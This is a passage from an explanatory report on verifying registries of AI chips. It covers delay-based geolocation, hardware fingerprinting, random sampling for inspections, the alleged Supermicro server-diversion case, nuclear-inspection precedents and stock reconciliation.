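The server was therefore within 79 kilometers of that point if the signal went through fiber. Radio signals travel through air at nearly the speed of light, so a verifier that doesn't know the route should allow about 118 kilometers. Each measuring point gives a circle, and the server must be where all the circles overlap. With 168 points around the world, Alpay and Alpay placed the B200 within 44 kilometers of the data center that the provider had named.

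An operator can delay an answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a quick reply to a server in Singapore shows that the chip is near Singapore, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away. Each millisecond of the chip's processing time that the verifier can't account for adds 100 kilometers to the radius of the area where the chip could be. The measuring points must also report accurate data. Alpay and Alpay discarded one of their original 169 because it reported a delay too short to be possible from its distant registered location.

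Timing can also expose relayed answers. Suppose a computer at Site A forwards each challenge to a genuine chip 3,000 kilometers away and passes on the signed reply. The detour adds 30 milliseconds, which a verifier expecting a reply in one or two milliseconds will notice. The verifier has to time the signed reply rather than an ordinary network signal, which the computer at Site A could answer immediately. But if the operator has stolen the chip's key, the computer can also sign the reply immediately, and the timing will look right.

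Interest in this method comes mainly from export control, where the question is usually which country a chip is in. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) called delay-based checks the most promising approach. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had built an optional feature that could indicate a chip's country. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill requiring location verification for advanced AI chips, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which cites IEEE Spectrum.

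Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared signal-delay checks with the alternatives. Feldgoise says in an interview in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that they considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and automatic geolocation, and asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria. The other methods, including satellite positioning and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, all fell short on security.

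The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of physical inspections and delay checks. Delay checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar in every scenario. Feldgoise still says delay checks have serious limitations, and he recommends supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up suspicious cases.

The result does not carry over easily to a chip registry. An export official wants to know whether a chip has gone to China, and a circle of 79 kilometers is often enough to tell. (It is not always enough to identify the country, since a circle of that size around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia.) A registry verifier may need to know whether 1,000 chips are at Site B or in an unregistered warehouse 20 kilometers away, and the delay would be consistent with either location.

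Chips in storage or transit are harder to verify because they have no power and cannot respond to checks. The verifier knows only where such a chip was when it last responded. If a chip responded from Site A on Monday and was in a truck on Tuesday, its failure to respond would look the same as a breakdown. Daily checks would show within a day that something had changed, which is a useful lead, but not where the chip had gone. The verifier could not locate the chip through these checks unless it came back online under its own identity.

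### Recognizing the silicon itself

A fingerprint could replace a device key that the operator might steal. Laor, Mehanna and colleagues showed in *DRAWNAPART* (2022) that a website could distinguish between computers with identical graphics hardware and software. They gave the graphics chip small drawing tasks and measured slight differences in speed between its execution units, the parts that do calculations in parallel. They worried that advertisers might track people this way. A verifier would use the same differences to recognize chips that an operator has agreed to identify.

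Tee and Happel tested a method on 24 H200s rented from a cloud provider. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. Small differences between chips affect the order. A seed, a number given to the program, determines which threads (streams of instructions) take part and how long each one waits. A different seed produces a different fingerprint, so an old answer can't be reused for a new seed.

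The verifier would run the program on each chip before sale, using many seeds, and store the results. Later it would send the chip one of those seeds and compare the new result with the stored one. Tee and Happel ran the program 480 times, with 10 runs for each of 2 seeds on every chip. They used eight of each ten runs as stored fingerprints and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from a single run and 100 percent of the time from the better match of two runs.

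These are good results for 24 chips, but identifying chips in a registry of 20,000 is much harder. An error rate of 1.2 percent would mean 240 wrong identifications in each round of checks. Two runs might eliminate these errors, but the lower bound of Tee and Happel's confidence interval for two runs is 98.5 percent accuracy, which would mean 300 errors. The true figure could also be worse, because a chip has more similar chips among 20,000 than among 24. However, the verifier usually wants to know whether a chip is the one registered as number 004417, which is easier than working out which of 20,000 chips it is. The verifier would still have to decide how close a match to accept, and the published accuracy figures don't measure how often it would then accept the wrong chip.

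Preparing the fingerprints would also take time. Each run lasts about 2.9 seconds, so eight runs for one seed take 23 seconds. If the verifier wanted a fresh seed every day for five years, the manufacturer would have to run the program for nearly 12 hours on every chip before selling it. A fresh seed every month would reduce that to about 23 minutes per chip. For chips already in use, such as the invented operator's, someone trustworthy would have to be present when the first fingerprints are taken.

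Tee and Happel intend the method to be combined with delay checks, which is harder still. To find the signal delay, the verifier must subtract the 2.9 seconds of computing from the response time. Making the program run 1 percent faster would save the operator 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip 2,900 kilometers farther away without changing the total. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the computing time must be consistent and that an operator might speed it up. They add that researchers do not yet know whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature, or whether somebody could simulate a chip well enough to imitate it.

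Alpay and Alpay designed their "topology certificate" for a customer who rents a chip and wants to know whether the provider delivered the right one. The customer runs a program that measures how long each of the chip's processing units takes to reach different parts of its memory. The table of delays is the chip's fingerprint. The program condenses it into a summary and combines hashes of the summary, the program and the settings into a small certificate. Anyone can check the certificate without owning an AI chip or trusting a manufacturer's key.

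The fingerprinting tests used five rented chips: a V100, an H200, an RTX 5090, an RTX PRO 6000 and a B200. The RTX 5090's fingerprint hardly changed during six hours at full load. The measurements also distinguished between generations, because the V100, H200 and B200 organize their memory differently. That would help a verifier detect a chip registered as the wrong model.

Alpay and Alpay report 100 percent accuracy in identifying a particular chip, but that figure comes from comparing one RTX 5090 with one RTX PRO 6000. These are different products that can be told apart by their number of processing units (170 and 188). Alpay and Alpay didn't test two chips of the same model, and rely on earlier research for the claim that the method would work on them. There is therefore no measured error rate for telling one H100 from 19,999 others, which is what verifying a registry requires.

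The location results varied with the number and position of measuring points. The best result placed the B200 within 44 kilometers, and the same approach placed the V100 within 270. An earlier test of a server in Sofia, using 30 points, produced a circle with a radius of 3,168 kilometers and did not rule out Reykjavik.

Alpay and Alpay's claim that the fingerprint prevents a proxy from answering in the chip's place seems too strong. In the B200 test, the timed reply came from a network port on the server, while the fingerprint came from a separate program running on the chip. Recording both in a certificate makes later alterations detectable, but it doesn't prove that the chip was behind that port. The design also assumes that the person running the program wants an accurate answer. A customer does, but an operator filling in its own registry may not, so the verifier would have to rent the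 chips itself or find another way to control the test.

News reports have recently also used "fingerprinting" to mean inferring which family of chips a model was trained on. Researchers at UnemploymentLabs did this for Nvidia chips using statistical patterns in published models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. Their method can distinguish Hopper from Blackwell, but it can't identify an individual chip or show where it was.

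### Whether to trust the chip at all

Researchers disagree about how much a verifier should rely on evidence from the chips themselves. Onni Aarne of IAPS would build on it. He notes in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that processors and network chips can already attest to their identity and software, but only separately. He proposes extending attestation to a whole data center and adding security cameras and access controls that outsiders could check for tampering. Operators might accept this partly because customers also want proof that a data center is secure. The technology still needs common standards before governments can require it.

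Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose stronger hardware, in which an auditable processor would monitor each AI chip and a secure enclosure would protect both. They accept that current firmware protections do not fully withstand physical attacks. For verification, they think it is enough if nobody could tamper with a large number of devices without leaving evidence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reaches a similar view after assessing 20 hardware mechanisms, and compares the standard with the one nuclear inspectors use.

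The drawback is that chips built with the new components would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, by Petrie and Aarne's estimate. Adding the components to existing chips would be quicker, but the components might then be easier to remove. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most necessary for a treaty are also the least developed.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, assumes a more hostile situation, in which each side is a government working with all its domestic companies and has the best hacking capabilities in the world. Cankaya would use keys, seals and fingerprints only to supplement other defenses. His rule is that a government should not trust any information-processing chip that it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can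 sabotage a chip by changing the distribution of chemical impurities in the silicon, without adding any circuits, and that the change is almost impossible to see with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

His alternative is to have each side check the other's devices with its own. Inside the data center, the verifier's devices would hash the traffic entering and leaving each group of servers and send out only the hashes. A fiber splitter would give the operator a copy of that output to compare with hashes computed on its own hardware. The splitters are simple pieces of glass that both sides can inspect. Guards, cameras and sensors would prevent anyone from rewiring the system. Verification would then depend less on the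 identity of each chip, because the hashes would cover everything passing in or out of a group of servers. The operator would keep the underlying data, and the verifier could later demand a random sample for checking in an isolated environment on the site.

Both camps want physical security, so they disagree mostly about whether one side should accept a signature from a chip made by the other side's industry. Anyone who controls Nvidia's root key could certify a device key that is not in any chip. A US regulator checking a private data center can reasonably discount that possibility, but a Chinese inspector checking an American data center cannot, because the US government might compel Nvidia to help. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip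 location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Even a domestic regulator would have a problem with Google's chips, because Google would be both the issuer of the certificates and the operator of the chips.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* suggests a partial compromise in which neutral organizations verify how chips are made, with the strictest checks for the most critical ones. That might give rival governments more reason to trust a certificate, but the study concludes that no single technique provides enough protection.

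On present evidence, Cankaya seems right about rival states, because neither keys nor fingerprints have passed the kind of test that such a verifier would need. His own system is also unproven, and he presents it as a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. A domestic regulator would probably not need to guard every site and hash all its traffic, because device keys, timed answers and occasional visits could expose most false entries. Somebody would still have to visit at the start to confirm that the key listed for chip 004417 belongs to the board in rack 112, server 3, slot 5.

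## Inspecting a sample of the hardware

Checking every board by hand would be too slow for routine use. If two inspectors need 20 minutes to open a server and read its eight boards (an assumed figure), five such teams would take about four working weeks to check the invented operator's 2,500 servers. Inspectors can instead check a random sample and calculate how many false entries they might have missed. The calculation holds only if the operator can't influence which chips they inspect or the test results, and most of the procedure is designed to prevent such influence.

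### The order of an inspection

An inspection begins with a copy of the registry that nobody can alter afterwards. The operator certifies that the copy is correct as of a set time, say 8 a.m. on 1 March, and gives it to the inspectors. If the operator would rather keep the list in the building, it can instead hand over a commitment that fixes the list's content. Without this step, the operator could wait to learn which entries the inspectors had chosen and correct only those. The copy should cover both sites, including storerooms and repair benches, and any chips in transit.

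The operator then stops moving hardware. Technicians may not install, remove or swap chips until the inspectors finish, but customers' work can continue. A short freeze causes little disruption because, at the assumed rate of 400 replacements a year, only about one chip a day fails. A technician can replace it after the freeze or in front of an inspector.

Once the list is fixed and the hardware is no longer being moved, the inspectors choose the sample by drawing random numbers on their own equipment. If neither side trusts the other's computer, they can roll five ten-sided dice to get a number from 0 to 99,999. They divide it by 20,000 and use the remainder to pick an entry, rolling again if they already have that one.

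The inspectors should name each rack only when they reach it, rather than give the operator the whole selection at once. If 200 of the 20,000 entries are false, a sample of 296 will contain only about three of them. An operator that knew the whole selection in advance would therefore need only about three chips to pass, rather than 200, and could take them from racks that the inspectors had already checked.

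At rack 112, the inspector looks for server 3, slot 5. An empty slot is a discrepancy, even if a technician soon arrives with chip 004417 from another room. If the slot holds a chip, the inspector tests its identity. For the quick test, the server stays running while the inspector reads the serial number through software or has the chip sign a challenge with its device key. Reading serial numbers off the operator's own management screen tests very little, because the operator can control what it shows. For the slow test, the inspector has the server shut down and slid out, then examines the boards. A sensible plan would use the quick test on the whole sample and the slow test on part of it.

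Finally, the inspectors record what they found at each position, when, by which test, and how the operator explained any difference from the registry. Both sides sign the record. They should agree on what counts as an error before the visit, because it will be harder to agree afterwards. One workable rule is to count a missing chip as a false entry until the operator produces it, even if a repair ticket explains its absence.

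### How many chips to check

Let N be the number of entries, D the number of false ones and n the number of entries the inspectors check. The verifier chooses n so that the chance of missing every false entry is at most b.

Take the false entries one at a time. The chance that the inspectors miss the first is the share of entries they leave unchecked, 1 − n/N. If they miss it, the second false entry is one of the N − 1 entries that remain, so their chance of missing that one too is 1 − n/(N − 1). Continuing to the last false entry gives

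b = (1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − D + 1))

The denominators run from N down to N − D + 1, and their average is N − (D − 1)/2. Putting the average in place of each one makes all D factors equal:

b ≈ (1 − n/(N − (D − 1)/2))^D

Taking the D-th root of both sides and solving for n gives the sample size:

n = (N − (D − 1)/2)(1 − b^(1/D))

For the invented operator, N is 20,000. Suppose the verifier accepts a 5 percent chance of missing everything. If 200 entries are false,

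n = 19,900.5 × (1 − 0.05^(1/200)) = 19,900.5 × 0.014867 ≈ 296

If only 20 are false,

n = 19,990.5 × (1 − 0.05^(1/20)) = 19,990.5 × 0.13911 ≈ 2,781

Both results follow a rough rule. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false entry, inspectors need a sample large enough to contain about three false entries on average. If false entries are ten times rarer, inspectors need to check nearly ten times as many chips.

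| False entries among 20,000 | Why the number might matter | Checks for a 5% chance of missing all | Checks for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 percent of the registry | 59 | 90 |
| 322 | Enough chips to reach the MIRI draft's prohibited limit in 90 days | 184 | 282 |
| 200 | 1 percent of the registry | 296 | 453 |
| 20 | Half a rack | 2,781 | 4,112 |
| 4 | Enough chips to reach the MIRI draft's approval limit in 90 days | 10,542 | 13,675 |

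The sample also has to grow with the size of the registry if the verifier tolerates a fixed number of false entries rather than a fixed percentage. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of 200 false entries, the verifier has to check about 2,970 chips in a registry of 200,000, ten times as many as in a registry of 20,000.

If 200 or more entries were false, inspectors who checked 296 chips would have at least a 95 percent chance of finding one. Finding none doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that fewer than 200 entries are false, because that also depends on how likely the operator was to cheat. This sample size only works if the verifier fails the registry over a single false entry. If the verifier wants to excuse one as a clerical slip and keep the risk of passing a registry with 200 false entries at 5 percent, it needs a sample of about 470.

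One of the formula's three assumptions is that the verifier chooses entries at random, so that each has the same chance of selection. If the operator steers the inspectors away from the last 25 racks in the hall, and all the false entries are there, the sample will contain no false entries, whatever its size.

The formula also assumes that the test never passes a false item. If the test catches a false item only half the time, inspectors need roughly twice as many checks, or about 592 for the 200 false entries. If false items always pass, even inspecting all 20,000 chips would not reveal any of them.

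The last assumption is that nobody swaps chips after the sample is selected. Freezing hardware movements, naming the selected racks only shortly before they are inspected, and posting someone at the door of the data hall all help prevent this.

An inspector who opens a server might as well check all eight boards. The 296 chips of a random sample would be spread across about 280 servers, so this would increase the number of chips checked to about 2,240 with little extra walking. How much it helps depends on how the operator has arranged the false entries. If there is one false board in each of 200 servers, opening 36 servers is enough. If the operator has removed 25 whole servers, as one that understood the plan would, the inspectors must open 281, and checking the extra boards in each adds nothing.

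### From the floor back to the list

Inspectors can find false entries by picking entries from the registry and looking for the chips in the hall. To find unlisted chips, they have to pick positions in the hall and check whether the chips there are in the registry. The same formula applies, with N as the number of positions in the area and D as the number holding unlisted chips. Suppose the operator has put 1,000 unlisted chips in the main hall at Site A beside the 10,000 registered ones. Picking 32 of the 11,000 positions at random would give the inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one unlisted chip. They must draw up their own list of positions by walking through the building, because the operator's floor plan might leave some out.

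Inspectors can do some checks without sampling. Site A should have 250 racks, which one person can count in about an hour. If the inspectors count 262, the operator needs to explain up to 480 extra chips. Inspectors should also check storerooms, loading bays and any locked room with a thick power cable running into it, because an operator hiding chips is unlikely to put them in the main hall.

False labels could also cause an inspector to miss unregistered Nvidia chips. In December 2025, federal agents arrested a New York man whom prosecutors accuse of hiring workers to relabel Nvidia chips with an invented brand, "Sandkyan", according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. An undercover agent had watched the relabeling at a New Jersey warehouse that May, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day.

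### One chip counted at two sites

Suppose the operator has secretly sold 1,000 chips from Site B and kept their registry entries, leaving 10,000 chips at Site A and 9,000 at Site B. Inspectors visit Site A on Monday and find every chip they look for. On Tuesday the operator takes 125 servers out of Site A, relabels them and trucks them to Site B. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the load weighs around 16 tonnes. On Thursday the inspectors find every chip they look for at Site B, and they report that the registry's 20,000 entries are accurate when the operator has only 19,000 chips.

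Checking whether any chip appears in both samples would not catch chips borrowed from Site A. The operator's staff escorted the inspectors there and know exactly which chips they touched, so they would send only the others. Stickers and copied serial numbers would not expose the swap either, but a device key would if each registry entry lists one, because a borrowed chip would sign with a key that belongs to an entry at Site A.

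The most direct remedy is to inspect both sites at once. Two teams arrive on the same morning, the freeze starts at the same minute at both sites, and each team draws about half the sample. Any chips in transit when the freeze starts go on a separate list, and an inspector checks them when they arrive. This takes twice as many people for half as long, so the extra work is mostly coordination.

If the verifier has only one team, it can seal Site A before leaving. A seal on a rack door shows whether anyone has opened it, but the site has 250 racks, so it may be easier to seal the few exits large enough for a server. Cameras on the loading bays could replace the seals if the verifier controls them and somebody checks the recordings before the verifier accepts the result from Site B. Either measure has to last only until Thursday, which is much easier than making it last for a year.

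None of this stops the operator from borrowing chips from another company. To prevent that, the verifier would have to inspect both companies at the same time or make sure no trucks arrived just before the visit.

### The Supermicro case

In a New York criminal case, prosecutors allege almost every trick that an inspection has to resist. On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York summarizes the case in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S.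 Artificial Intelligence Technology*, and says that every fact in the summary should be treated as an allegation.

According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company order servers from Supermicro as if for its own use. The company, which the indictment calls Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, which allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China without the necessary license. Servers worth at least $510 million were allegedly shipped to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

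Company-1 then resembled an operator whose registry had thousands of false entries. Supermicro's compliance team grew suspicious as the orders increased, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment. Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. He also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-center space for all the servers it was buying.

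The defendants also allegedly filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, physical replicas that didn't work. Prosecutors published photographs of some that stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025. Executives including Liaw allegedly corresponded about bringing in 100 people, some of them forklift operators, to stage the servers, and about arranging meals and a shuttle bus, according to Law in Action's *For the Love of Motherland*, a blog post that draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. One of Supermicro's auditors was allegedly enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, instead of being in the warehouse, while Liaw's team took photographs of the staged servers to send to him.

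The Commerce Department carried out the second inspection in December 2025. It was a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Some of the August dummies were allegedly used again. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unboxed them, used a hair dryer to loosen and reattach labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and servers, and packed them into Supermicro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

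Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the court will sentence him in September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared before it. *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty in April. His trial is due in March 2027, after a delay that *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) links to a grand jury's demand for company documents. The claims against Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

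Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. Fortune (2026) reported that an investigation led by Supermicro's independent directors found no evidence that management knew of the alleged smuggling. Singapore is investigating separately. Its Home Affairs Ministry complained on 13 November that Supermicro had cooperated only to a limited extent, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

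If the allegations are true, each act undermined a different part of the inspection.

| Alleged act | Assumption it defeated | What would have made it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy servers in place of real ones | The test can tell a false item from a real one | Opening or switching on a few servers that the inspector picks |
| Serial-number stickers moved to the dummies | An identifier stays with its own hardware | Reading an identifier from inside the chip |
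| Photographs sent to an absent auditor | The verifier chooses the sample and does the testing | Accepting only what an inspector has seen in person |
| A "friendly" auditor and managed access | The person choosing is independent and can go anywhere | An inspector whom neither buyer nor seller selects |
| Dummies relabeled before the December visit | Nobody can substitute hardware once they know what the inspectors will check | Naming the warehouse only at the last moment |
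| The August dummies used again | An item that passes once is the item the list describes | Recording a feature of each item that is hard to copy |

A larger sample would not have helped an auditor who checked only boxes and stickers, because every dummy would have passed. A better test, such as looking inside the servers, would have needed only a very small sample. For example, if a warehouse holds 2,500 servers and four in five are dummies, an inspector who looks inside two at random has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one dummy.

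Checking that a server is real is harder in a warehouse than in a data center, which may be one reason to stage a deception there. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, too much for an ordinary wall socket, so inspectors would need a test bench with its own power supply to run it. They could open the server without powering it, but a careful forger might have put scrap boards inside. A dummy would be easier to detect in a working data center because it would produce no heat and do no work, and the operator's customers would complain.

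The verifier should pay extra attention to chips listed in the registry as spare, failed or in storage. If 400 of the operator's 20,000 chips are listed this way, a random sample of 296 will include only about six of them. Inspectors could instead check all 400, which would fill about 50 servers, and sample the rest.

### What nuclear inspectors do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power and research to weapons, also relies on records kept by those it monitors. Under *INFCIRC/153* (1972), the basis for most of its safeguards agreements, a country must have a system of accounting for its material, and the agency independently verifies the system's findings. A plant's operator periodically counts all its nuclear material and gives the agency an itemized list. In a physical inventory verification, inspectors then compare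 the list with the plant's accounts, select items at random and measure them.

The IAEA bases its sample size on the amount of missing material that would matter. Its *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which a state might be able to make a bomb. If a plant has 100 cans holding 2 kilograms each, someone who wanted 8 kilograms would have to empty four. With N = 100, D = 4 and a 10 percent chance of missing all four, the formula gives a sample of 44 cans. A chip verifier can start in the same way from the 322 chips that could reach the MIRI draft's prohibited limit in 90 days, which gives a sample of 184.

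The glossary also distinguishes three kinds of defect. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing from an item. In a partial defect, a substantial part is missing, and in a bias defect, a little is missing from each of many items. Inspectors need more accurate instruments to find each successive kind. A dummy server is a gross defect, and a server with four of its eight boards missing is a partial one. Bias defects have no counterpart in chips, because nobody can remove a little material from each of 1,000 chips and make another chip from it. A chip inspector therefore needs less precise measurements than a nuclear inspector, but has more trouble confirming an item's identity.

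The two-site trick is also old. The glossary calls it "borrowing" and describes simultaneous inspections at several plants as a way to detect it.

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is a better guide to choosing what to inspect when the host might prepare for the visit. Its protocol let each side make up to 18 inspections a year. The visiting team had to give at least 32 hours' notice before landing, but it named the base only after it arrived. The host then had to restrict movements there. Because the hosts knew that an inspection was coming but not where, a crew of 100 with forklifts would have had to prepare every base.

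At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts exposed its front end so the inspectors could count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect the design. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. If 10 of a base's 150 missiles had carried more warheads than declared, inspecting one missile would have had only a 7 percent chance of detecting the violation. The treaty could rely on such small samples partly because inspections recurred and satellites monitored the bases between inspections. It also gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier, which inspectors could compare with the data the two countries exchanged.

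This precedent has lapsed. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Chips are easier to verify than warheads and plutonium in one way and harder in others. A chip can carry a secret key that no other chip has, whereas one kilogram of plutonium can stand in for another of similar composition. But plutonium emits radiation that its owner can't switch off, so an inspector can measure it through the wall of a can, while a chip without power emits nothing. Servers are also more numerous than missiles and easier to move. New START limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and moving a missile takes special vehicles. The invented operator alone has 2,500 servers, each of which would fit in a van. Someone who diverts a working server can also use it the same day,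 whereas a thief needs time and a workshop to turn plutonium into a weapon.

### What more certainty costs

The direct cost of opening servers is small. If each of 280 servers is out of service for an hour, the operator loses 2,240 chip-hours, or half a percent of one day's capacity. At an assumed rental price of $3 a chip-hour, that is less than $7,000.

The indirect cost may be much larger. When many chips work on one training run, removing a single server can stop all of them. Suppose that the 10,000 chips at Site A are training one model, and that each interruption stops the run for 15 minutes while it restarts from a saved copy. If the inspectors open 140 servers one after another, the operator loses 350,000 chip-hours, worth about $1 million. The operator would much prefer to pause once and have all 140 opened together. But then the inspectors would have to reveal their whole selection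 at that site, which could let the operator substitute chips. They could agree to the pause if they had enough people to guard the hall while they worked. Otherwise, they could test most of the sample through software and open a few servers when the run next pauses for maintenance.

Confidentiality may worry the operator more than the expense. Inspectors in a data hall can see how the operator connects its chips, whose names are on the locked cages and how much equipment is idle. An inspector who touches a server could also plant something in it. The usual compromise, as with New START's covers, is to show inspectors only what they need for the count. The operator's technician would open the server while the inspector pointed to parts and read their identifiers. Screens would hide the cabling of neighboring racks, and the inspectors would take away only identifiers and results.

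Better identity tests make that compromise easier. An inspector can trust a serial number read through software only if she trusts the machine that displays it. She will therefore want to connect her own machine, which the operator has good reason to refuse. If the chip instead signs a fresh challenge, the operator's laptop can pass the challenge in and the answer out, because altering either would make the signature check fail. The inspector still has to make sure that the answer comes from the chip in front of her and not from one elsewhere.

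The verifier can also choose between one large inspection and several small ones. Checking 69 chips gives an even chance of finding at least one of 200 false entries. Four such visits in a year, each with a new random sample, would have about a 94 percent chance of catching an operator that left the entries in place. That takes 276 checks, slightly fewer than the 296 in the single inspection, and gives the verifier an even chance of finding a false entry within the first quarter. However, it requires four freezes instead of one. Unannounced visits also make it expensive to keep a warehouse of dummies ready, which may deter more cheating than a larger sample would.

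Sampling becomes inefficient when the verifier needs to detect only a handful of false entries. To detect 20, inspectors would have to visit about 1,750 of the 2,500 servers. To detect four, they would need to sample 10,542 chips, spread over all but about six of the servers. A verifier with a tolerance that low should rely on attestation by every chip and use inspectors to follow up failures.

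## Finding chips that were left off the registry

Attestation and inspection cannot find chips in a building the verifier does not know about, so the verifier has to work out from other parties' records how many chips the operator should have, and then look for any that are missing from the registry.

### Balancing the stock

The calculation is the same one a shopkeeper does for a stockroom:

Opening stock + receipts − transfers − returns − retirements = closing stock

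Receipts are chips that arrive from outside. Transfers go to another company, returns go back to the manufacturer, and retirements are chips that the operator scraps. Moves between the operator's own sites don't count because they leave the total unchanged. Suppose the invented operator began a six-month period with 18,000 chips, received 2,600, transferred 400, returned 150 and scrapped 50:

18,000 + 2,600 − 400 − 150 − 50 = 20,000

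The result matches the registry, but every number in it comes from the operator. An operator that left a delivery off its registry would leave it out of its receipts too, so the balance tests the registry only if someone else supplies some of the figures. The verifier asks the operator's suppliers, who report shipping 2,900 chips in the same six months. The closing stock should then be 20,300, which leaves 300 chips unaccounted for. If those chips are unlisted and running, they could reach the draft treaty's prohibited limit in a little over three months.

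Comparing two sets of records and explaining every difference is called reconciliation, and most differences turn out to be dull.

| Possible explanation for the 300 | Where the verifier can check |
|---|---|
| The chips were on a truck when the period ended | Delivery notes, and the next period's receipts |
| The operator refused a delivery, and the supplier logged it as a sale | The supplier's credit notes |
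| The supplier issued the same invoice twice | Serial numbers on both invoices |
| One side counts each of a B200's two dies, the other counts packages | Model names on the invoice |
| The chips belong to a customer who rents space at Site B | The customer's own registry |
| The supplier billed the operator but delivered to a sister company | The delivery address, then a visit |
| Thieves took them on the way | Police report and insurance claim |
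| The operator has them and did not register them | Whatever is left when the other explanations fail |

The verifier should ask suppliers for serial numbers as well as totals. If the registry lists 300 fewer chips than the suppliers' records, the verifier can then identify which chips are missing, and the operator has to account for each one.

An operator can also hide chips by overstating how many left. If it admitted receiving 2,900 chips but claimed to have transferred 700 instead of 400, the sum would again come to 20,000. The verifier therefore has to confirm how many chips left as well as how many arrived. It can look for transferred chips in the receiving company's registry and for returned chips in the manufacturer's repair records. Scrapped chips have no recipient whose records it could check. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and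 certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them and runs them somewhere else.

The International Atomic Energy Agency does the same calculation with nuclear material. Its *Safeguards Glossary* defines "material unaccounted for" as the difference between the amount in a plant's records and the amount physically there. A plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or a powder nearly always shows some difference, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. If a plant processes 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1 percent, its records could be off by 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that might make a bomb, even if nothing was stolen. According to the glossary, the difference should be zero in places that hold only countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, and any other figure should be investigated.

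Chips can be counted exactly, so an operator can't attribute the missing 300 to measurement error. Differences in timing or definitions can still cause a temporary gap, but both leave paperwork, and a verifier that keeps asking should be able to reduce the gap to zero. The method's weakness is that it relies on the opening count. If the first figure of 18,000 left out 1,000 chips, the records will still balance every six months and the method will never reveal those chips.

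### Sales, customs and loan records

Chip makers and server makers have the most useful outside records. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales data from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. Most chips pass through a server maker on the way to a data center, so the verifier can check the two sets of records against each other. However, an operator's name won't appear in the manufacturer's files if it buys used chips from a bankrupt competitor, or buys through a distributor that sells to many companies.

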